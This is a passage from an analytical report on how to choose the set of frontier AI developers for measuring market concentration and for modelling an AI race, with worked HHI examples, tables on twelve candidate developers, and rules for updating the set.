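Even revenue depends on how a company records its sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules, and the choice depends partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

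OpenAI had annualised revenue of $50 billion in autumn 2026, calculated by its own method. The $70 billion that news outlets reported in September came from an attempt to give investors a figure comparable with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion from the end of September, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). The table combines the implied September figure of about $71 billion with both OpenAI figures. The last row adds six other developers, each with an invented revenue of $10 billion.

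| | OpenAI's partner sales net | OpenAI's partner sales in full |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| OpenAI's share of the two | 41% | 50% |
| HHI, these two only | 5,151 | 5,000 |
| HHI, with six others | 2,485 | 2,609 |

Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full turns a clear Anthropic lead into a tie. This lowers the HHI if the set contains only those two firms, because their shares become more equal, but raises it if the set includes six more firms, because the top two then account for more of the total. In this case, the increase takes the index past the old 2,500 threshold.

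Revenue for the two companies should be measured on the same basis, and counting the full value of each sale is practical because that figure exists for both. But if the market also includes cloud companies that sell access to models, the market total can count some revenue twice. For example, Amazon might count its cut of a Claude sale as revenue while Anthropic counts the whole sale.

The dates of the revenue figures matter nearly as much as the accounting. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that Anthropic's actual revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion. Multiplied by four, that is $67 billion a year, $4 billion below the annualised figure for the end of the quarter. Using Anthropic's October figure of $81 billion instead of the end-of-quarter figure, while keeping OpenAI's at $50 billion, would raise Anthropic's share of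 their combined annualised revenue from 59 to 62 percent.

### When some shares are unknown

Most of the twelve candidates do not publish comparable revenue figures, so an analyst will often know a few large shares and only the combined total of the rest. The analyst can then calculate a lower and an upper bound for the index.

Suppose three developers have shares of 30, 20 and 15 percent, and unknown others hold the remaining 35. The squares of the three known shares add up to 1,525, which is the lower bound because the others' squares add almost nothing if the 35 percent is spread over very many tiny firms. For the upper bound, the analyst assumes the unknown firms are as large as possible. If none can be larger than 15 percent, the highest total comes from two firms with 15 percent and one with 5, which add 475 points and bring it to 2,000. If that limit is uncertain, one firm might hold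 the entire 35 percent, and the bound rises to 2,750.

The range of 1,525 to 2,000 includes the 1,800 line, so the analyst can't say which side of it the market is on. If the analyst also knew that the largest unknown developer had no more than 5 percent, the upper bound would be 1,700, which would put the market below the line.

Akimitsu's OpenRouter figure is a lower bound of this kind because it does not square the small developers' pooled share. The largest developer had 19 percent and no other reached 16, so the index has an upper bound of about 1,640, with one firm at 19 percent, five at almost 16 and one at 1. OpenRouter was therefore below the 1,800 line in July 2026 however the pooled share was divided, which is a stronger result than the point estimate of 1,149.

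The compute figure is less secure because it excludes all developers other than the five. Suppose the others held 10 percent of all compute. The index would then fall from 2,219 to 1,897 if they were a single developer, or to about 1,797 if they were many tiny ones.

When market share data are too poor to use, the US Department of Justice's guidelines allow authorities to use a simpler method, counting the significant competitors. The Department says this works best when shares are hard to measure or when a clear gap separates those competitors from smaller rivals. Both conditions often hold in AI. But the method needs a defensible rule for which competitors are "significant", so analysts still have to decide which developers to include.

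### Why the index does not give the chance of winning

Concentration is an imperfect guide to market power, even within a well-defined market. Akimitsu notes in a review of the economics literature that a firm may gain share because it is more efficient, and that what matters is why concentration rose. The index is even less reliable in a race model, because it measures current market shares and does not predict who will finish first.

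Two markets with the same HHI can be very different races. Suppose that in one, two developers have 50 percent each, and in the other, one developer has 70 percent and nine others share the remaining 30 equally. Both have an HHI of exactly 5,000 and an effective number of 2. If the shares reflected capability, the first would be a very close race, while the second would have a leader far enough ahead to slow down. The HHI doesn't measure the gap between the top two developers, which determines how cautious the leader is in Armstrong's game with known capabilities.

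Market shares may not reflect capability. DeepSeek's share of inference rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months, according to Du, but by mid-2026 its best model was at least ten months behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The best argument for using revenue in a race analysis is that revenue pays for the next generation of AI models. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). But Meta and Google can pay for training from other businesses, so their AI revenue is a poor measure of how long they can keep racing.

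An analyst can apply the HHI formula to chances of winning instead of market shares. In Gan's baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, and each rival wins about 22 percent. Squaring these percentages and adding them gives an HHI of 4,047, or an effective number of 2.5 racers. If contest sensitivity were twice as high, the leader would win 75 percent of the time and the effective number would fall to 1.7, even if nobody's sales or models changed.

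That effective number is a fair summary of how open the race is, but it shouldn't replace N in Gan's formula for the racing hurdle. The formula assumes N labs with identical chances, and a field with one leader and two followers doesn't behave like two and a half equal labs. A better approach is to give each developer its own lead or lag and solve the model for unequal labs.

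## Assembling the set and testing how much depends on it

An analyst who has already seen the result can usually find a reason to include whichever developers produce it. The best protection is to make the choices in a fixed order and write each one down before starting the next:

1. State the purpose, such as modelling a race, measuring market power or designing an agreement to slow down.
2. Fix the date of the evidence and the period the set has to cover.
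3. Apply the tests that match the purpose.
4. Combine developers that act as one.
5. Decide whether members count equally or by weight.
6. Compute the result.
7. Vary the set, repeat the calculation and report the range.

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of how AI companies charge for their products, is a good example of the record-keeping this takes. Before starting the analysis, its author wrote down a reason for including each company picked for its unusual pricing. The author also left out their own employer.

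The second step is easy to skip. A concentration figure describes one quarter or one year, so the set only has to be right for that period. A race model covers a later period. In Gan's model, the race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the AI Futures Project team's median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. If the race then takes 18 months, it ends between 2028 and 2032. Anyone choosing the set in December 2026 is partly guessing who will be competing several years later.

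In the third step, a market study should start from substitution. A race model needs each developer's capability lag and compute, plus any evidence that the leaders react to that developer. People designing an agreement to slow down also need to know which government could bind each developer.

### The twelve candidates in one table

The market column shows demand on OpenRouter in 2025, as a stand-in for the hypothetical monopolist test. Compute is in H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The lag is in months on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of 16 June 2026. The rank in brackets comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which on 4 September placed Meta third among all labs, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google.

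| Developer | Market substitution | Compute | Capability lag (rank) | Independence | Resources to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Clear demand | 1.7 million | 0 (top two) | Microsoft owns about 27% | $50 billion annualised revenue |
| Anthropic | Clear demand | 1.2 million | 2 (top two) | Amazon and Google own stakes | $81 billion annualised revenue |
| Google | Clear demand | 1.6 million | 4 (7th) | Owns part of Anthropic | Other businesses |
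| Meta | Some demand | 1.0 million | 6 (3rd) | No major link found | Other businesses |
| xAI | Clear demand | 0.6 million | 10 or more (4th) | SpaceX owns it | SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown for own models | Unknown | Owns about 27% of OpenAI | Other businesses |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown for own models | Unknown | Anthropic's largest investor | Other businesses |
| Mistral | Some demand | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft's stake is under 1% | Unknown |
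| DeepSeek | Clear demand | Unknown | 10 or more (below 7th) | A trading firm backs it | Chip supply uncertain |
| Alibaba | Some demand | Unknown | 7 (below 7th) | Unknown | Other businesses, chip supply uncertain |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | 7 (5th) | Unknown | Chip supply uncertain |
| Zhipu | Unknown | Unknown | 7 (6th) | Unknown | Unknown |

Compute is unknown for seven of the twelve developers, including all four Chinese ones. Treating "unknown" as "fail" would leave only American developers in the set, simply because researchers have better data on American companies. Some cells are also more reliable than others. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) rates each revenue figure as confident, likely or uncertain, and an analyst could do the same for every cell here.

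xAI's position depends heavily on the test and the date. In March 2026 it was second on Arena's preference leaderboard, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In June it came last of nine on the Epoch index, and in September it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, by then with a newer model, Grok 4.5. An analyst relying on any one of these results could be confident and wrong.

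The resources column is there because a developer with money and chips can recover from a bad model. Around the start of 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked the labs on the quality of their AI. It judged Anthropic, Google and OpenAI effectively tied, and called xAI's Grok 4 "underwhelming" and Meta's Llama 4 "a bust". But Meta had about a million H100 equivalents at the time, and by September it ranked above Google. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes both companies' recovery in August, though an investor and a Meta employee it quotes still put them behind the leaders.

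No link in the table is known to give one candidate control of another's research, so all twelve stay separate at step four. Some candidates still rely on others for computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names five main suppliers of computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, and three of those suppliers are candidates themselves.

### A narrow, a middle and a broad set

| Set | Rule | Members | Best use |
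|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Under six months behind, with at least half the largest developer's compute | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | A race decided within a year or two |
| Middle | About a year behind or less on at least one credible measure | The narrow set plus Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek | A longer race, or an agreement to slow down |
| Broad | Trains its own large models | All twelve | A first pass at market power, and a list of possible entrants |

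The narrow set is the least stable. Meta meets the compute condition but misses the lag condition by five days. An analyst using the September ranking would probably have included Meta and excluded Google, which has since released Gemini 4 Carbon. Only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly belong on this evidence, so a sensible range for the narrow set is two to four developers.

The middle set suits an agreement because developers outside the agreement can catch up while its members wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A plan for a two-year pause that ignored the four Chinese developers would overlook the main reason it might fail. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four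 to 14 months. Under a six-month cutoff, the best Chinese developer would have moved in and out of the set several times.

The broad set is only a starting point for a concentration study, and Microsoft's and Amazon's own models might add very little to the index. If evidence on substitution later shows that customers treat some of the twelve as a separate market, the analyst should calculate an index for that market.

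### Weighting developers by how far behind they are

Counting members equally makes a developer 18 months behind as important as the leader. An alternative is to give each one a weight that falls with its lag:

weight = e^(−κ × lag in months)

Here κ is contest sensitivity, as in Gan's model. Dividing each weight by the total gives each racer's chance of winning. Applying the formula used for market shares to these chances gives the effective number of racers.

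Take an invented field with three level leaders, two developers nine months behind and three more 18 months behind.

| | κ = 0.075: weight | κ = 0.075: chance each | κ = 0.3: weight | κ = 0.3: chance each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaders | 1 | 20.9% | 1 | 31.8% |
| Two at 9 months | 0.51 | 10.6% | 0.07 | 2.1% |
| Three at 18 months | 0.26 | 5.4% | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| Effective number | 6.2 | | 3.3 | |

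At the lower value, the five followers together have a 37 percent chance of winning, so leaving them out would be a serious error. At the higher value, their combined chance is about 5 percent, and a three-lab model would be close enough for most purposes.

The example is illustrative. Gan fitted the κ of 0.075 to an assumed three-lab race, so using it to decide whether there are three labs is partly circular. The fit also determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. Gan assumed a share of 50 percent. With a share of 25 percent, the same fit would give a κ of 0.15 and the invented field would have 4.4 effective racers, while a share of 75 percent would give a κ of 0.05 and 7.0 effective racers.

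An analyst can also choose κ by estimating how uncertain each developer's finishing date is. The weights in Gan's model give the chance of winning the commercial prize, which a later arrival can still take. But the same formula gives the chance of arriving first if the errors in the developers' estimated finishing dates are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The standard deviation of those errors is about 1.28/κ months, which is 17 months when κ is 0.075 and about four when κ is 0.3. A value closer to 0.3 therefore suits an analyst who thinks the dates are predictable to within a few months.

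The formula gives 8.5 effective racers at κ = 0.075 and 4.2 at κ = 0.3 when applied to the June lags of the nine developers in the middle set, with "10 or more" counted as ten. Removing xAI and DeepSeek lowers the first figure to 6.7 and the second only to 3.9, so whether those two belong matters much more if κ is low. These figures assume that each developer's lag at the end of the race will equal its public lag today, which is generous to developers whose chip supply is shrinking.

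### What the range does to a conclusion

The narrow set had two, three or four members, depending on how strictly the analyst treated Google and Meta. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two members, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. It stays at 81 percent above four, so the middle and broad sets don't raise it further if their members are treated as equals.

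The conclusion that racing is more likely than not to end in catastrophe therefore holds for every version of the set, provided the reader accepts Gan's other assumptions. The number of labs hardly matters if the choice is between four and twelve, but it does matter if the choice is between two and three.

Some conclusions reverse when the number of labs changes. Gan shows that when one lab slows down slightly on its own, its rivals slow too if the ratio of the prize to what each surviving lab keeps anyway is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. Gan sets that ratio at 3. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival slows. With three it is exactly 3, so the rivals don't react to a small change. With four it is 8, so the rivals speed up if they have any computing power left to move into research. An analyst advising a company on whether to slow down first could therefore give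 opposite advice depending on whether Meta was in the set.

It helps to compare the effect of the set with that of the other inputs:

| What changes in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two labs to four | 53% to 81% |
| Prize share of 25% to 75% | 49% to 81% |
| Full-speed race of 9 to 36 months | Between 66% and 79% |
| Assumed danger at full speed of 25% or 75% | 25% or 75% |

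The number of labs matters about as much as the size of the prize and more than the length of the race. The assumed danger at full speed matters most, because the result is nearly equal to it. Once the narrow set is known to contain either three or four labs, refining that assumption is probably more useful than settling membership.

Concentration can be even more sensitive to the choice of set. The five developers whose chips Epoch AI tracks have an HHI of 2,219 among themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and these five developers use only about 38 percent of them. If the set included every user of AI chips and all the other users were small, the HHI would be about 330. The 2,219 figure is the relevant one for rivalry between frontier developers, and the 330 figure for whether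 a newcomer could find chips to rent.

Economists have had the same trouble measuring concentration in other industries. Akimitsu cites one study that found U.S. product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. Another found that the typical narrowly defined market became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019.

The write-up should give the central, highest and lowest results and name the developer whose inclusion changes the result most. To find that developer, the analyst recalculates the result with each member left out in turn, which takes nine extra calculations for the middle set. The analyst should then repeat this with a second value of κ or a second share measure, since a different developer may change the result most.

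### Inclusion rules that analysts have published

Race scenarios tend to be the vaguest about which developers count. The AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing assume three frontier companies without naming them or giving a rule. With six companies, the limit in the group's example would be about 0.5 percent risk per company per month instead of 1 percent. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same group, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, but as examples of where computing power will concentrate.

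Epoch AI has formal criteria for its database of AI models, including reliable documentation that a model exists and evidence that someone trained it. For its database of companies, You and colleagues state that there are "no formal criteria for selection", which is much better than implying that there are. They prioritised companies that were near the frontier or commercially significant, and had seven at the time. They classed Microsoft and Amazon as cloud companies, which is defensible, but a reader can't tell what either would have to do to qualify.

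The documentation for Epoch AI's estimates of chip use has a clearer rule. Epoch AI (2026) aims to cover the developers with the most compute and any others that are globally competitive in capability or technical progress, such as the leading Chinese labs. So far it covers five companies, all American, which it says largely reflects its research progress and not necessarily its priorities. Those five are therefore an incomplete list of frontier developers.

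The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of companies' safety practices, comes closest to the full procedure. It covers companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute took its model rankings from Arena on 11 April 2026 and links to an archived copy. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more round because it was still investing in new models. DeepSeek then released V4 before the index came out, so dropping it would have looked like a mistake within weeks.

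The resulting nine companies match the middle set, except that Mistral replaces Moonshot. Mistral is included because of the regional rule, which makes sense for a scorecard meant to compare safety practices around the world but would make no sense in a race model. The cutoff also matters, since Stanford HAI placed DeepSeek in Arena's "top tier" in March, only a month before the institute found it outside the top ten.

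Lists borrowed from other scorecards can include or omit developers for reasons that don't matter to a race analysis. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Microsoft declined to take part and Zhipu didn't reply, so their absence shows nothing about their models. The index included Midjourney to represent image generation. It excluded developers that are not companies and those that released no foundation model in 2025. Both exclusions are sensible for the index's purpose, but the first would remove a government laboratory, which a race model should keep.

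*Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index of pluralism in AI, applies the same criteria to government consortia and non-profits as to companies, with a cutoff date of 30 September 2025. Those criteria cover anyone who maintains a widely available generative AI service and controls its releases, which is far too broad for analysing a race. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts companies that significantly extend a frontier model, for example by giving it tools, as well as those that train their own. That suits an auditor, who cares about what the finished system can do, but it would include companies that depend on a competitor for their next model.

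### How the work goes wrong

It is hard for an outsider to prove that an analyst chose the set to suit the conclusion. One sign is a membership rule that first appears alongside the result. Another is several borderline decisions that all move the figure in the same direction. If the analyst excludes Meta for being six months behind but includes Google despite it ranking seventh, the reader should ask how the figure changes when Meta is included and Google is excluded.

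An analyst has probably used a legal threshold to define the market if the set of competitors grows every year while competition stays the same, or if the set includes odd members such as Aramco.

Readers can tell that a list of developers is out of date from the models it cites. FutureSearch's ranking was reasonable when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were new, but within nine months two of the developers it ranked as laggards had passed one of its three leaders on a major index. A paper that doesn't date its list is worse, because readers have to work out the list's age from the model names.

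Writers who use "frontier" to mean "well known" often list followers among the leaders. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes Black Forest Labs and Stability AI, both known for image generation, in a table of major frontier laboratories. Those firms may well lead in images, but a model that gave each of them the same chance as OpenAI of building the first artificial general intelligence would badly overstate the number of racers. Rerunning the model with weights instead of equal chances is a quick check. If the effective number of racers falls by half, the original list probably included many followers.

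Late entrants are the hardest to catch, because the usual data cover a company only once it has a product. The same paper lists AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun launched in Paris in 2026 with €890 million of first-round funding. It is working on "world models" that learn from reality instead of from language alone, so it would not show up on OpenRouter or in a language benchmark, yet it could matter a great deal if its approach worked. In share data, a steadily growing "other" category is the warning sign.

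### Entry, exit and review

An analyst who will update the set needs rules for changing it, and these should make it harder to remove a developer than to add one. If six months is the cutoff in both directions, Meta could enter and leave the narrow set with every release. The analyst could reasonably add a developer when it is less than six months behind on two indices that share few tests, and remove it only when it has been more than nine months behind at two reviews in a row. The analyst should remove a developer immediately if it stops training large models or loses the team that trained them, as Inflection did.

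Joining the candidate list should be much easier. A developer could qualify with a model less than a year behind on any credible index, or with enough chips for a training run a tenth the size of the largest. A spending threshold would catch some companies before they release anything. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests a similar trigger for regulation, based on a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing power. ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia passed the lower compute threshold in 2025, so the next review of the twelve candidates should start with them.

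Leads at the frontier have seldom lasted much more than three months, so a quarterly review makes sense for the narrow set. For the other sets, a review every six months is probably enough, which is also the interval the AI Safety Index uses. A merger, a new export rule or a surprising release should prompt an extra review. At each review, the analyst should calculate the result for both the old and new sets. If concentration falls only in the new set, the fall comes from the change in membership, and the existing members' shares may not have moved.
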